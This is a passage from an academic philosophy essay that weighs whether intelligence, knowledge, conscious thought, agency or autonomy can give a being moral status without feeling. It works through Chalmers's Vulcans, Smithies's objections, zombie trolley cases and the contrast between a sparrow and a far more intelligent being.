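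Sidgwick then asks whether that relation is worth having apart from any conscious experience that accompanies or results from it. On calm reflection, he finds that it is not. He adds that people tend to admire knowledge roughly in proportion to the happiness it produces. Discoveries that looked useless have often turned out to be useful, and curiosity is a pleasure. On this view, Ross's better-informed universe seems better because we cannot help expecting it to be happier, even though Ross told us to assume that it isn't.

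If the extra knowledge were only the number of grains of sand on every beach, hardly anyone would think it made a universe much better. Sidgwick can explain this by saying that the knowledge is useless, and Ross by saying that it is shallow, because he values knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts. To tell these explanations apart, we need knowledge that is deep but useless. For example, the last people on a dying planet might work out how the universe began, and enjoy this exactly as much as the card games they would otherwise have played. Anyone who still thinks it better that they found out agrees with Ross, and Sidgwick would find it hard to explain that judgment by the usefulness of the knowledge.

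Sidgwick also observes that when people disputed whether experiments on live animals were legitimate, both sides argued about the effects on happiness. That suggests they did not think knowledge alone could justify the cruelty, though they may still have given knowledge some value.

G. E. Moore objected to the first part of Sidgwick's case in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick had to show that happiness is the whole of what is ultimately good, not just that knowledge is worthless without consciousness. A violin without strings makes no music, but it doesn't follow that the strings would sound just as good without the violin. Similarly, knowledge might make an enjoyable life better and yet be worth nothing to someone who enjoyed nothing. Crisp asks why appreciating something could not add to a life without enjoyment if it can add to a life with it. A possible answer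 is that some things, like the violin, contribute only in combination with others.

Ross has a reasonable case that knowledge is good in itself, but he compares how much people understand, not how intelligent they are. A physics student today understands more about the laws of nature than Archimedes did, and nobody concludes that she is more intelligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross also holds that knowledge as a mere condition of the intellect is no better than pleasure. It is better only when it fulfils a desire for knowledge, because that desire is virtuous. A being that absorbed facts easily but did not care about them would gain little by this standard.

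### Perfection and unity

Perfectionists connect value more closely with a being's abilities. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the best-known modern defence of the view, Thomas Hurka holds that the good consists in developing what is central to human nature, including the capacities to reason about what is true and what to do. A mathematician who proves a theorem uses one of these capacities well, and on this view that is good even if she would have enjoyed a day at the beach more.

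It is less clear that perfectionism ranks the intelligent being above the sparrow. A sparrow that flies, feeds and raises its young well does what is central to its nature. If the good lies in perfecting one's own nature, the sparrow may do better than a brilliant but lazy being. Crisp raises the same problem when he asks why, if value lies in fulfilling one's potential, we rate Mozart so far above a mouse that excels by the standards of mice. Hurka rates understanding as better the more general it is and the more it explains, and that scale could apply to any species. But then Mozart ranks above the mouse because of the scale, not because he better fulfils his nature.

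Sidgwick grants that people value talents largely as means to other things, and that the use of talents could still be part of what is ultimately good. But he doubts that thinking is good in itself, because a thought, considered only as a passing event in someone's mind, seems to him quite neutral once we set aside the feeling that accompanies it and its relation to the truth. A perfectionist can reply that this leaves out what made the thought excellent, since grasping a truth is an achievement and we cannot judge an achievement without considering what it achieved.

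Robert Nozick suggested a more general measure in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), that a thing has value in itself to the degree that it unifies diverse material. He called this its degree of organic unity. A rubbish heap has little organic unity because its contents are hardly unified, and a blank wall has little because it contains little to unify. A good painting combines unity with diversity, and so does Newton's theory, which explains the tides and a falling apple by the same few laws. Nozick thought that this measure roughly matched the usual ranking of people above other animals, animals above plants and plants above rocks. A sparrow has a high degree of organic unity because many different processes in its body work together to keep it alive. A mind that connects everything it knows would presumably have an even higher degree.

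Sidgwick also offers hedonists an answer to this. Apart from the qualities of human beings, he finds nothing good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. So a beautifully unified landscape that nobody could ever see would have no value. This doesn't settle whether unity gives minds value, because the intelligent being is conscious. But of two equally rich and well-organised minds, one could be happy and the other in constant pain. If their unity is the same, something else must explain why the happy one's life is so much better.

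Sidgwick also demands that anyone who values truth or beauty as well as happiness provide a common standard for comparing them. He says that without one we cannot decide how much pain to accept for the sake of a truth, and that he could not find or construct one. Nozick's proposal is a possible standard, but it is hard to see how one would measure pain in terms of unity.

### Two copies of the same mind

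Understanding may be valuable without being valuable for the one who understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Hurka has suggested that philosophers should drop the phrase "good for" because it is ambiguous, but Crisp thinks the distinction is fundamental. The comparison with the sparrow requires this distinction, because destroying a great mind might be bad only in the way that burning a masterpiece is.

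People value some things partly because they are rare. A stamp can become rarer when someone burns other copies, even though the stamp itself doesn't change. A thing can also be irreplaceable without being rare. An ordinary wedding ring may be one of thousands, but its owner would not accept another from the same factory. If value in its own right is strictly the value a thing has in itself, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, neither rarity nor a special history can supply it, since both involve other things. But people may care about a thing's rarity or history without finding either useful.

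Crisp asks whether we would value physics at Einstein's level as highly if everyone were about as clever as he was. If we wouldn't, part of what we admire in Einstein is that so few people can do what he did. Yet if understanding relativity is good for a person, it should be just as good for her when her neighbours understand it too.

Suppose there are two exact copies of the more intelligent being, in separate rooms, working on the same problem, and someone painlessly destroys one of them. Every idea and memory survives in the other copy. If the being mattered only as a rare mind, this would be a small loss, and the survivor would be rarer than before. But if understanding was good for the being itself, the loss is as great as it would be without a second copy, because the destroyed copy will never solve the problem and gains nothing when the other one does. Anyone who still thinks the act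 is terrible must therefore think the victim mattered as more than a rare mind.

The test is imperfect. Some people may say that two exactly matching streams of thought are one experience happening in two places, so nobody has died. We can answer this by letting the copies live apart for a week, after which they have different memories and are plainly two beings. But someone who thinks survival is the continuation of memory and character may then say that the victim has lost only a week, because a being with all its earlier memories lives on. This person finds the loss small without regarding the victim as a treasure. Ten years apart would make that reply much weaker, but the minds would no longer be alike, so killing one would again deprive the world of something unique.

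Suppose the killer now destroys the second copy as well. The second victim loses as much as the first, but this time the world also loses its only remaining mind of that kind. If the second killing seems worse, rarity may explain the difference. Killing the last sparrow of a species likewise seems worse than killing a common one, although the bird loses no more. Most people who consider the original comparison probably imagine a sparrow that is one of millions and an intelligent being that is one of a kind. Step 4 of the argument attributes the remaining gap to intelligence, so it has to rule out rarity too. The simplest way is to imagine a world in which such beings are as common as sparrows.

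### Does the thinker have a claim?

If thinking is a valuable activity, we have a reason to keep it going, as we do with a great orchestra. A claim, unlike this kind of reason, is owed to the being itself. Anyone who ignores the claim wrongs that being, and the being can usually release others from it.

Killing a brilliant mathematician would seem no less wrong after she gave up mathematics to keep bees. But if the value of her proofs were the reason not to kill her, most of that reason would be gone. The value of her proofs would also give other people a reason to keep her doing mathematics, yet she could properly tell them to leave her alone. Destroying one thinker to create two others who were just as good would increase the amount of valuable thinking, but the first thinker could still object to being destroyed.

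If understanding is good for the one who understands, the case that the intelligent being has a claim to be spared is stronger, because there is a reason to spare it for its own sake. But the sparrow's summer is good for the sparrow, which is the same kind of reason to spare the sparrow. Understanding would make the intelligent being's loss larger without giving it a different kind of claim. It also would not explain why killing the being still seems worse when it has only a minute to live, since it would learn almost nothing in that minute.

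In the same book, Nozick based people's moral claims on how we treat them not only on organic unity but also on each person being a self that seeks value, which he called a "value-seeking I". The mathematician is still such a self when she is keeping bees.

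## Conscious thinkers that cannot feel pleasure or pain

The mathematician enjoyed her bees and presumably her proofs. When a thinker can also enjoy things and suffer, it is hard to tell how much of the wrong in killing it has to do with its thinking. Chalmers's imagined Vulcans avoid this problem because they think and act consciously but have no feelings. If killing a Vulcan seriously wrongs it, the capacity to suffer can't be the only thing that gives a being moral status.

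The name comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans have emotions but learn to control them, whereas Chalmers's Vulcans have no emotions at all. They would never eat something just because it tastes good, and nothing makes them angry. They can still have goals, such as advancing science, helping the people around them or looking after themselves, which they pursue because they judge them important. Chalmers thinks a Vulcan's experience is much poorer than ours and would not choose to become one, but a life that few of us would choose may still matter a great deal.

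### Five Vulcans and an hour's drive

Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans, depending on your choice. He thinks you should not kill the five Vulcans to save the human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to shorten your journey by an hour. If the choice is between one human and one Vulcan, he allows that the human's future joy or suffering might decide the matter. But he considers killing a Vulcan roughly as serious as killing a human, and far more serious than killing a chicken.

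The case of the drive shows very little by itself. Saving an hour is such a poor reason to destroy anything that killing the Vulcan would be wrong even if its life had only a little moral weight. The trolley case requires Vulcans' lives to have more weight. If five of them are worth at least as much as one human life, and the value of lives can be added in this way, then each Vulcan's life is worth at least a fifth of a human's.

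Chalmers admits that his judgement about Vulcans is at first a brute intuition, so he adds an argument. He imagines conscious humans whose feelings are only ever very slightly pleasant or unpleasant. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is odd that a Vulcan should matter far less just because it lacks those slight feelings. If they matter only a fraction as much, then people today with a narrow emotional range presumably matter much less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

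This argument works well against someone who thinks that moral status rises with the range of a being's feelings, but less well against someone who thinks that any capacity for feeling is enough. The second person can reply that losing the last trace of feeling matters more than losing all the rest, because after that nothing feels good or bad to the being. Chalmers may also have to accept a sudden drop in moral status, since he is attracted to the idea that conscious thought gives a being full moral status. We could imagine humans whose conscious thoughts become fewer and simpler until none are left, and ask him why losing the last faint thought should make such a difference.

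### Whether there could be a Vulcan

Some people doubt that Vulcans are possible because they think every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, gives examples of feelings that seem to come with thinking itself, such as curiosity, a sense of effort, or a sense that an idea is coming easily. A Vulcan that worked on a hard problem without any of these feelings would be very unlike a human mathematician.

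Chalmers replies that many ordinary experiences seem to have no such quality. Seeing a grey wall, for example, need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Scientific models of feeling also allow for neutral states, and it is hard to deny that there is a neutral point between positive and negative feelings. This shows that a mind can have neutral moments, though not that all its moments could be neutral. But anyone who says Vulcans are impossible has to show that thought cannot exist without feeling, not just that the two go together in humans. Even Shepherd, who thinks feeling is present throughout human thought, expects this to be very hard to show.

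No known human is a Vulcan, though a few people partly resemble one. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. People with anhedonia, which often accompanies severe depression, are much less able to feel pleasure. Animals are unlikely to be Vulcans, because feeling seems to be among the oldest kinds of consciousness. Chalmers thinks AI systems are more likely candidates. Engineers have standard ways of building something like perception and thought into a machine, but no agreed way of building in feeling, so he takes seriously the possibility that conscious AI systems will exist before any that can feel.

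Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, accepts that Vulcans are possible but thinks we tend to imagine them wrongly. We may take away bodily pleasures and leave others in place. He borrows the example of an injured motorcyclist who is too heavily anaesthetised to have any sensations but is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased about that, or about anything else. We may also picture someone like Spock, who has weak feelings, rather than someone with none. And we may forget that hope, fear and longing are feelings too, and imagine a Vulcan being disappointed that its research is about to fail, which it could not be.

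### Wanting without liking

Vulcans also need to be able to want things, and some philosophers think that wanting depends on feeling. On their view, part of wanting something is feeling pleased when one gets it or thinks of getting it. A Vulcan would then want nothing. A being that wants nothing arguably has no interests, and without interests it has no moral status.

Chalmers points out that Kant seems to have had a similar doubt. In his lectures on metaphysics, Kant said that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know objects "without being moved by them". If he was right, a Vulcan could calculate but could not set its own ends, so it would lack the capacity on which Kant based dignity.

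Chalmers replies that Vulcans can want things in the ordinary sense. A Vulcan scientist believes that her research matters, makes plans to advance it, and does what she thinks will make them succeed. Humans also do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and argue that separate brain systems produce them and that each can occur without the other. This evidence comes from brains that have both systems, so it doesn't directly show that a creature could want things if it had never been able to like anything. Chalmers claims only that if wanting can occur without liking, it is hard to see why a being could not in principle be able to want things but unable to like them.

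Chalmers distinguishes desires that depend on feeling from desires that depend on judgement. We may want a good meal because we will enjoy it, but someone may want to advance science because she thinks it important, whether or not she enjoys the work. Vulcans have only the second sort, which Chalmers thinks matters morally about as much as the first.

Smithies objects that this makes desire too easy to have. If being disposed to pursue a goal is enough for desire, then a zombie, which behaves as we do without being conscious, also has desires. Anyone who wants to grant moral status to Vulcans but not to zombies therefore needs something more than motivation. Chalmers answers that such desires give a conscious being moral status, but he does not have the same intuition about a zombie.

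### Significance without status

Smithies shares Chalmers's reaction to the hour's drive but explains it differently. Destroying a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour would also be monstrous, though neither has moral status. Both have moral significance because what happens to them affects beings whose lives can go well or badly. Likewise, if people value Vulcans highly enough, killing one may be very wrong even though it does not wrong the Vulcan.

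Chalmers replies that even if the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, killing it for no good reason seems about as bad as killing a human for no good reason, and bad in much the same way. The trolley case supports him better than the drive case does. Anyone who would let a human die to save five Vulcans is not treating them like paintings, since few people would let a human die to save five paintings, especially ones nobody would ever see.

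But Smithies has another way to explain why a Vulcan's life seems precious. He accepts that consciousness may have value in its own right, as a beautiful world might even if nobody ever saw it, but he denies that this makes consciousness good for the one who has it. He uses an example from the philosopher Andrew Lee, in which a universe contains a single creature that experiences only pain. Smithies finds it awesome that consciousness exists there at all, but he thinks it would be better for the creature if it had never been conscious. If he is right, we might feel that something of value is lost when a Vulcan dies, yet have no reason to spare it for its own sake.

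Lee's example also raises a problem for the view that consciousness is always good for the one who has it. Suppose that being conscious for a day is worth 1 unit of welfare to any creature. A creature that spends the day in mild pain worth -0.5, and experiences nothing else, would then have a good day, worth 0.5 on balance, which hardly anyone would accept. One could make the value of consciousness so small that any pain outweighs it, but then it could not explain why killing a Vulcan is as bad as killing a human.

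### The man who turns on radios

Besides offering another explanation of an intuition, Smithies argues that nothing can be good or bad for a Vulcan.

1. A being has welfare only if it wants some things for their own sake, or has similar attitudes, in a way that gives it reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give a being reasons to act only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what they are about.
3. So a being that cannot feel pleasure has no welfare.

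Since he assumes that only beings with welfare have moral status, he concludes that Vulcans have none.

The first premise develops the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and informed. Otherwise, a person's own good could be completely alien to her. For the second premise, Smithies uses an example by Warren Quinn, which he had also discussed in a 2019 paper with Weiss. Quinn imagines being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. Radioman, as philosophers call this man, doesn't do this to hear music or news, or for any other purpose. His behaviour is not a reflex either, and Smithies adds that he would not press a button if he thought it would set off a bomb.

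Quinn thought that this state might explain why Radioman turns on radios but could not make doing so sensible. Smithies agrees, and thinks the problem is that Radioman takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. A Vulcan also lacks this kind of pleasure, however elaborate its projects are, so on this view curing a disease is no better for the Vulcan than turning on a radio is for Radioman.

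Chalmers thinks Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do so, though not a very good one. More importantly, he denies that Vulcans are much like Radioman, because Radioman sees no point in what he is doing, whereas a Vulcan scientist thinks her work achieves something important. Smithies replies that this belief cannot justify doing the work if it is itself unjustified, and that if it is justified, it only passes on the justification that other reasons provide. He thinks only feeling can end the chain of reasons, because feeling pleased about something for its own sake needs no further reason.

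Chalmers points out that one could raise the same difficulty about any belief, including beliefs in mathematics. A mathematician cannot prove every belief from another, but she can start from intuitions that need no further support, or show that her beliefs fit together. He sees no reason why beliefs about what is important should be harder to justify. He seems to be right. A doctor on a night shift may get up to help a patient without feeling any pleasure at the prospect, and her action still makes sense.

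Even if a Vulcan has reasons to act, it doesn't follow that anything is good for it. Suppose a Vulcan doctor gives a painkiller to a crying child. The child's pain is an excellent reason to act, and Smithies says his view allows for moral reasons that don't depend on our desires. But the relief is good for the child. It is also good for the doctor only if she is better off for achieving what she judged worth achieving, even though success feels no different to her than failure would have. People who think welfare consists in fulfilling desires, or in achievement and knowledge as well as pleasure, can say that she is better off. Smithies thinks such a good would mean nothing to the one who has it.

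Mogensen (2025) may offer a way to avoid this dispute. He argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, he describes autonomy roughly as the ability to direct one's life by rational reflection. On this view, it could be wrong to lock up the Vulcan doctor even if captivity would not make her life worse, because she has decided to do something else. But many philosophers think autonomy requires desires about one's own desires, such as a dieter's wish that he did not want cake. If Smithies is right that Vulcans have no desires, they would not be autonomous in this sense.

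### Conscious motivation and the pure thinker

Luke Roelofs proposes a compromise between Chalmers and Smithies. On Shepherd's account of the argument, a being has moral status only if it has interests that matter morally, and those interests must be able to motivate it. Roelofs adds that the motivation must be conscious. So a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. These states include pleasure and pain, but also the conscious judgement that something is worth doing. If Vulcans are possible, they have moral status on this view, because they are what Roelofs calls "agents like me", who strive for things and can ask for help.

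Chalmers finds this view far more plausible than requiring feeling, but he thinks it may still leave out too much. He imagines a pure thinker, which has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. Avicenna's "flying man" and Descartes's pure intellects are similar, older examples. Chalmers thinks killing a pure thinker would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

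Roelofs could reply that the pure thinker does have motives, because thinking through a proof is something it does and presumably wants to do. Chalmers can suppose that the being lacks this desire and is simply disposed to think, but he admits that such a being may not be possible. It would also be rather like Radioman, since it would go from one line of a proof to the next without caring whether it reached the end.

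The pure thinker is a better test than the Vulcan of whether intelligence matters morally in its own right. A Vulcan can tell us not to kill it, and anyone who thinks it wrong to ignore a refusal has a reason to spare it that doesn't depend on its intelligence. A pure thinker with no desires would not mind being killed. It differs from a being without moral status only in that it thinks consciously and well. By Ross's standard its knowledge would be worth little, since he valued knowledge above pleasure only when it fulfils a desire to know.

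Chalmers's verdict is harder to accept in this case. Many people probably sympathize with the pure thinker because they imagine a mathematician absorbed in her work, who is curious about the answer and would hate to be interrupted. If we imagine the thinker without that curiosity, it is much less obvious that it has any reason to object to being killed.

### A creature on the sea floor

Philosophers in this debate also use a much simpler creature to test whether consciousness is enough for moral status. Chalmers describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and has no other experiences. He attributes the example to Smithies and mentions a similar case of Lee's. The Blob in Smithies's own paper also has other perceptions and simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but it feels nothing, never acts, and does not care whether it goes on existing.

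Mogensen imagines two organisms on the sea floor that are exactly alike, except that one sometimes experiences a faint brightness. He doubts that we owe it anything that we don't owe the other, because it has no desires and feels neither pleasure nor pain. It is hard to say what we could do for it. Shining a lamp on it would make it experience more brightness, but it would not enjoy the lamp or miss it afterwards.

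Smithies imagines that an accident will leave him in a permanent coma, and that he can choose between being unconscious and having a monotonous tune running through his head for the rest of his life, with no other experiences. He has no preference. He suggests that when people say they would hate to lose consciousness, they are thinking of experiences they value, such as the pleasures of drinking wine or thinking about philosophy, rather than consciousness itself.

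Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give partial moral status even to the creature that experiences only flashes of brightness, but he is much less sure about it than about Vulcans. He suggests that the creature would find its experience attractive if it were rational enough. But a creature that could reflect on and approve of its experience would have a very different mind, so its approval would be weak evidence of what the brightness is worth to the creature as it is.

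It is therefore doubtful that consciousness on its own gives a being moral status. This doubt doesn't extend to Vulcans, who have much more than bare consciousness. Smithies's thinking Blob is a bigger problem for Chalmers, who says any creature that can consciously think seems to him to have moral status, perhaps full status. The Blob that thinks "That is red" and the pure thinker that proves theorems both think without feeling or wanting anything. The main difference between them is how well they think. So anyone who would spare the pure thinker but not the Blob seems to give weight to intelligence itself, at least in a conscious being. But they might instead be admiring the theorems as one admires a great painting, which is no reason to spare the thinker for its own sake.

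### What could make a life without feeling matter

Shepherd finds both sides of this dispute somewhat compelling and asks how each could explain its verdict. Those who require feeling have a simple explanation, that pain is bad because of how it feels. They can also agree with the philosopher David DeGrazia that a being without feelings has nothing at stake. DeGrazia imagines conscious angels who aim to do what is right but feel nothing. He doubts that they have interests, since they would not care if they failed. Shepherd sees the appeal of treating such angels like a supercomputer that solves moral problems, which we could switch off without hesitation.

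Those who would protect Vulcans have a harder task. They might say that a Vulcan's experience is rich and the sea-floor creature's is not. But Shepherd asks why, if a flash of brightness is worth nothing, adding colours, then sounds, then sensations of touch should ever produce something of value. He imagines a small piece of brain tissue, grown in a laboratory, that has a stream of vivid visual experiences and does nothing else. It might be beautiful in a way nobody could appreciate, but it doesn't seem to have interests. The objection is not conclusive, because things that are worthless separately can be valuable together, as a lock and its key are. But we know what a lock and key do together, and we would want to know what the combined experiences achieve.

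Jonathan Birch suggests that the moral status of such a being depends on its interests and its awareness of what happens to them. In his view, a rational being that has thought about its goals and endorsed them has morally significant interests, whether or not it feels anything. Its moral status is higher if it consciously registers whether those goals succeed or fail. A Vulcan whose laboratory burns down is not upset, but it is aware that its work is gone. Shepherd objects that registering a fact is not usually valuable, and that a being without consciousness could also register the fire.

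Shepherd thinks the most promising explanation is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with things, and that this contact is good when the things are valuable. But it is hard to find enough valuable things that a Vulcan could be in direct contact with. According to many philosophers, we are in direct contact only with our own experiences, and most of the experiences we clearly value involve feeling. Shepherd can think of only a few that a Vulcan might have, such as the sense of losing oneself in deep meditation or of carrying out an action perfectly. These might give a Vulcan some moral significance, but they seem too rare to make its life matter as much as a human's. He adds that if what matters is being in touch with valuable things, knowing about them might be just as good, and it is not clear that knowledge requires consciousness.

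Chalmers tentatively proposes that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full status. He calls this view somewhat attractive but not obvious, and he sees that animals are a problem for it. If a dog consciously thinks that its owner is at the door, then on this view the dog has full moral status, and killing it would be as serious as killing its owner, at least as far as status goes. He says one might add conditions for full status, but doesn't specify them. Requiring more advanced thought would exclude the dog, but it would probably exclude human babies as well, and conscious thought alone would no longer give a being full status.

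### The sparrow and the Vulcan

Suppose the far more intelligent being is a Vulcan, which can't suffer. The answer to Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", is then yes only for the sparrow. Breaking the Vulcan's arm might disrupt its plans for a month, but it would cause no pain, unlike breaking the sparrow's wing.

The made-up figures from the comparison of the two deaths show how much depends on what welfare is. The sparrow's interest in surviving came to 0.6. Suppose the Vulcan has the same 50 years left and the same connection of 0.8 as the more intelligent being. If only pleasure and pain count, each of those years is worth nothing to the Vulcan, so its interest is 50 × 0 × 0.8 = 0. The sparrow's death is then worse, and would still be worse if the Vulcan had a million years left.

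If fulfilling a goal or understanding a proof is good for a Vulcan even though it feels nothing, a very small benefit is enough to change the result. The Vulcan's interest equals the sparrow's when each year of the Vulcan's life is worth 0.015 units, since 50 × 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.6. That is less than a hundredth of the 2 units that a year is worth to the sparrow. So someone who thinks unfelt achievements are even very slightly good for the one who achieves them can easily conclude that the Vulcan loses more.

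The views about moral status give the following results if we set aside effects on others.

| View | Sparrow | Vulcan | Worse death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status requires feeling (Smithies) | Has status | Has none | The sparrow's |
| Moral status requires conscious motivation (Roelofs) | Has status | Has status | Depends on what each loses, or on how much each counts |
| Any consciousness gives partial status, and conscious thought gives full status (Chalmers) | Partial status, or full status if it consciously thinks | Full status | The Vulcan's, unless the sparrow also has full status and loses more |
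| Either welfare or autonomy gives moral standing (Mogensen) | Has standing through its welfare | Has standing through its autonomy | Depends on how to weigh welfare against autonomy |

Smithies's view therefore reverses the usual verdict on the two killings. It implies that if we could save only the sparrow or the Vulcan, and nobody else would ever be affected, we ought to save the sparrow. We should even spare the sparrow a single second of pain rather than let a thousand Vulcans live, provided their lives had no other value that outweighed the pain. Mogensen rejects a milder result of this kind. He thinks it would surely be wrong to kill millions of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat, though he adds that this is not just because Vulcans are conscious.

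Smithies suspects that people who side with the Vulcans are influenced by how much Vulcans resemble humans. We can reduce that influence by imagining the Vulcan as a grey lump that never moves and communicates by tapping. It has spent forty years on a theory of gravity, says it wants to finish, and asks us not to kill it. In the other box is a sparrow with bright eyes. Many people would probably still save the lump, and that choice is hard to explain by its looks.

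A person who can't decide between Chalmers and Smithies still has a reason to save the Vulcan rather than the sparrow. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Vulcans don't matter at all and a 10 per cent chance that each matters as much as 100 sparrows. On average, a Vulcan then counts for ten sparrows, so she should save the Vulcan. Chalmers uses the same reasoning to explain why he would save a planet of zombies rather than a chicken, although he is inclined to think zombies don't matter. But this reasoning only tells us how to act when we are unsure. She may still make the wrong choice, because if Smithies is right, only the sparrow matters.

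The lump is a physicist with plans and a wish to live as well as a remarkable mind, so the judgment that we should save it doesn't show that intelligence is what counts. Suppose there is a second Vulcan, no cleverer than an ordinary person, that has spent forty years on a history of its village. Like the physicist, it wants to finish its work and asks us not to kill it. Chalmers's proposal gives the two equal status because both consciously think. If killing the historian seems just as bad as killing the physicist, then the physicist's greater intelligence was not the reason for sparing it.

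## Intelligence and agency without consciousness

The physicist and the historian were both conscious, which may be why killing either of them seemed so bad. Suppose instead that the physicist is a zombie that still works on its theory and asks us not to kill it, but experiences nothing. A zombie could be an atom-for-atom copy of a conscious being, or an unconscious system as similar to one as possible, so the example doesn't depend on whether exact unconscious copies of us could exist.

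### Zombies on the tracks

Chalmers again imagines a runaway trolley, this time with zombies on one track. He asks us to ignore anything the zombies might do to make other lives better.

| Choice | If we save the conscious being | If we save the zombies | Chalmers's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one zombie | Consciousness counts for something | Consciousness adds nothing that favours the human | Save the human (strong) |
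| One human or five zombies | Zombies matter much less than humans | Zombies may matter as humans do | Save the human (fairly strong) |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Zombies have no moral status | Zombies have at least some status | Unclear |

If one human outweighs five zombies, and we can add up the value of lives, a zombie's life is worth less than a fifth of a human's. It could still be worth far more than a sparrow's. The chicken case tests whether zombies matter at all, and people disagree sharply about it.

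Even if Chalmers knew that the zombies weren't conscious, he would still kill the chicken, because he would be uncertain whether zombies matter morally. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, then in expectation a thousand zombies matter as much as one chicken, and a planet of eight billion matters as much as eight million chickens.

Similar reasoning could justify protecting almost anything. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a thermostat matters as much as a chicken would have to let the chicken die to save two million thermostats. Hardly anyone would do that, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to take zombies more seriously than thermostats.

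Chalmers suggests that intelligence, rationality and agency may be enough for some moral status. He also points out that many people think trees matter in their own right without being conscious, and if a tree can matter, presumably a zombie can too. But trees aren't intelligent, so even if they matter, that isn't evidence that intelligence does.

### Whether having aims is enough

Agency looks more promising than intelligence alone as a basis for moral status, because a being with aims can succeed or fail. Delon, in *Agential value*, agrees with Smithies that a being has moral status only if its life can go well or badly for it. But he denies that a being must be able to feel for its life to go well or badly.

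1. All beings with welfare, and only those beings, have moral status.
2. Some things are good or bad for a being because they promote its aims, or because they involve using its agency, as planning, deciding, exploring and playing do.
3. So agency gives a being morally significant interests, and it is good for the being, other things being equal, when these interests are promoted and bad when they are thwarted.
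4. So agency is enough for moral status, even in a being that feels nothing.

Delon adds that being alive isn't enough for moral status, so his view doesn't give it to every plant. He also leaves open whether moral status can depend on merely possible beings, since there may be no actual agents without feeling.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls to 18. If that counts as having an aim, then opening a window is bad for the thermostat, which is absurd. A chess program is a harder case because it plans, decides between moves, explores lines of attack and plays a game, so it seems to do everything on Delon's list. Yet few people think we harm a chess program by beating it.

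Delon therefore needs to explain why the program's planning doesn't count. It isn't enough to say that the program's aim isn't really its own because programmers gave it that aim, since evolution gave the sparrow its aims and we don't discount them for that reason. Nor is it enough to say that a being needs many aims to weigh against one another, since a household appliance wouldn't matter morally just because it controlled the heating, the lights and the locks and traded one off against another.

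Another suggestion is that nothing matters to a chess program. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks things can matter to a being without consciousness if it has preferences, makes plans and acts on them. He imagines a civilisation of alien robots that have complicated aims but no experiences. A scientist from Earth captures one and is about to dissect it when its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks going ahead would be horrendous because the robots have agency.

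The mother's begging makes it hard to tell what we are reacting to, because we respond to a desperate voice before we ask whether anyone feels desperate. Suppose the robots instead send a printed notice saying that the captive has plans for next year and that they object to the dissection. Much of the horror disappears, though perhaps not all of it. The rest may be reluctance to destroy something that has plans, or a suspicion that it feels something after all.

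### Desires that nobody feels

Another argument starts from a popular theory of welfare, on which a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Suppose a man wants his wife to be faithful, and she deceives him for thirty years without his finding out. His life seems to have gone worse than he believed, although it felt the same to him as if she had been faithful. If a thwarted desire can be bad for someone without affecting his experience, perhaps it can also be bad for a being that has no experience at all.

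The step from the husband to the zombie is doubtful, because the husband is conscious. Chalmers suggests that consciousness may be necessary for other things to be good for a being, even if it isn't the only good itself. Knowledge, friendship and fulfilled desires would then benefit only conscious beings, because things mean something only to them. He calls this explanation speculative. People seem to have unconscious desires and knowledge, and it isn't obvious why these shouldn't count towards welfare. He also allows that zombies and forests might have a lesser kind of welfare that means nothing to them.

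It also matters whether desire requires feeling. If it does, a zombie has no desires. If a disposition to pursue a goal is enough, a zombie can have desires, but apparently so can a thermostat.

Mogensen considers a position between these two. In Qureshi and Wiblin's interview with him, recorded in December 2025, he suggests that real desires may require emotions, which may not themselves require consciousness. The ancient Stoics, for example, thought that to have an emotion is to accept a judgement about value, so fear is roughly the judgement that something bad is coming. A zombie might make that judgement. Mogensen thinks that current language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, probably lack the relevant emotions.

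A thermostat set to 18 degrees makes no judgement about that temperature. A chess program comes closer, because it scores each position, and a low score is something like a judgement that the position is bad. But the score concerns only the chances of winning. Unlike a being with richer agency, the program has no view on whether winning is worth anything.

### Directing one's own life

Mogensen also proposes that autonomy might protect a being even if nothing is good or bad for it. This proposal relies on this richer agency. It would give us a duty to leave the zombie physicist alone, but no reason to help it finish its theory, since finishing would do it no good.

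Autonomy may require desires about one's own desires. Some thermostats have something superficially similar, because one of their rules controls another by lowering the target temperature at night to save fuel. Nobody thinks such a thermostat is autonomous. It can't weigh saving fuel against having a cold bedroom and change the rule as a result. Similarly, a chess program can't consider whether chess is worth playing.

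So autonomy requires reflection, and philosophers often add further conditions. One is that the being's beliefs and desires must be reasonably consistent. Some think it must also value things that really are valuable. Others think it must have acquired its values in the right way. If someone used tiny robots to rewire a woman's brain so that she woke up with a stranger's goals, she might pursue those goals intelligently and reflect on them carefully, but she wouldn't seem autonomous, because someone else had put them in her brain.

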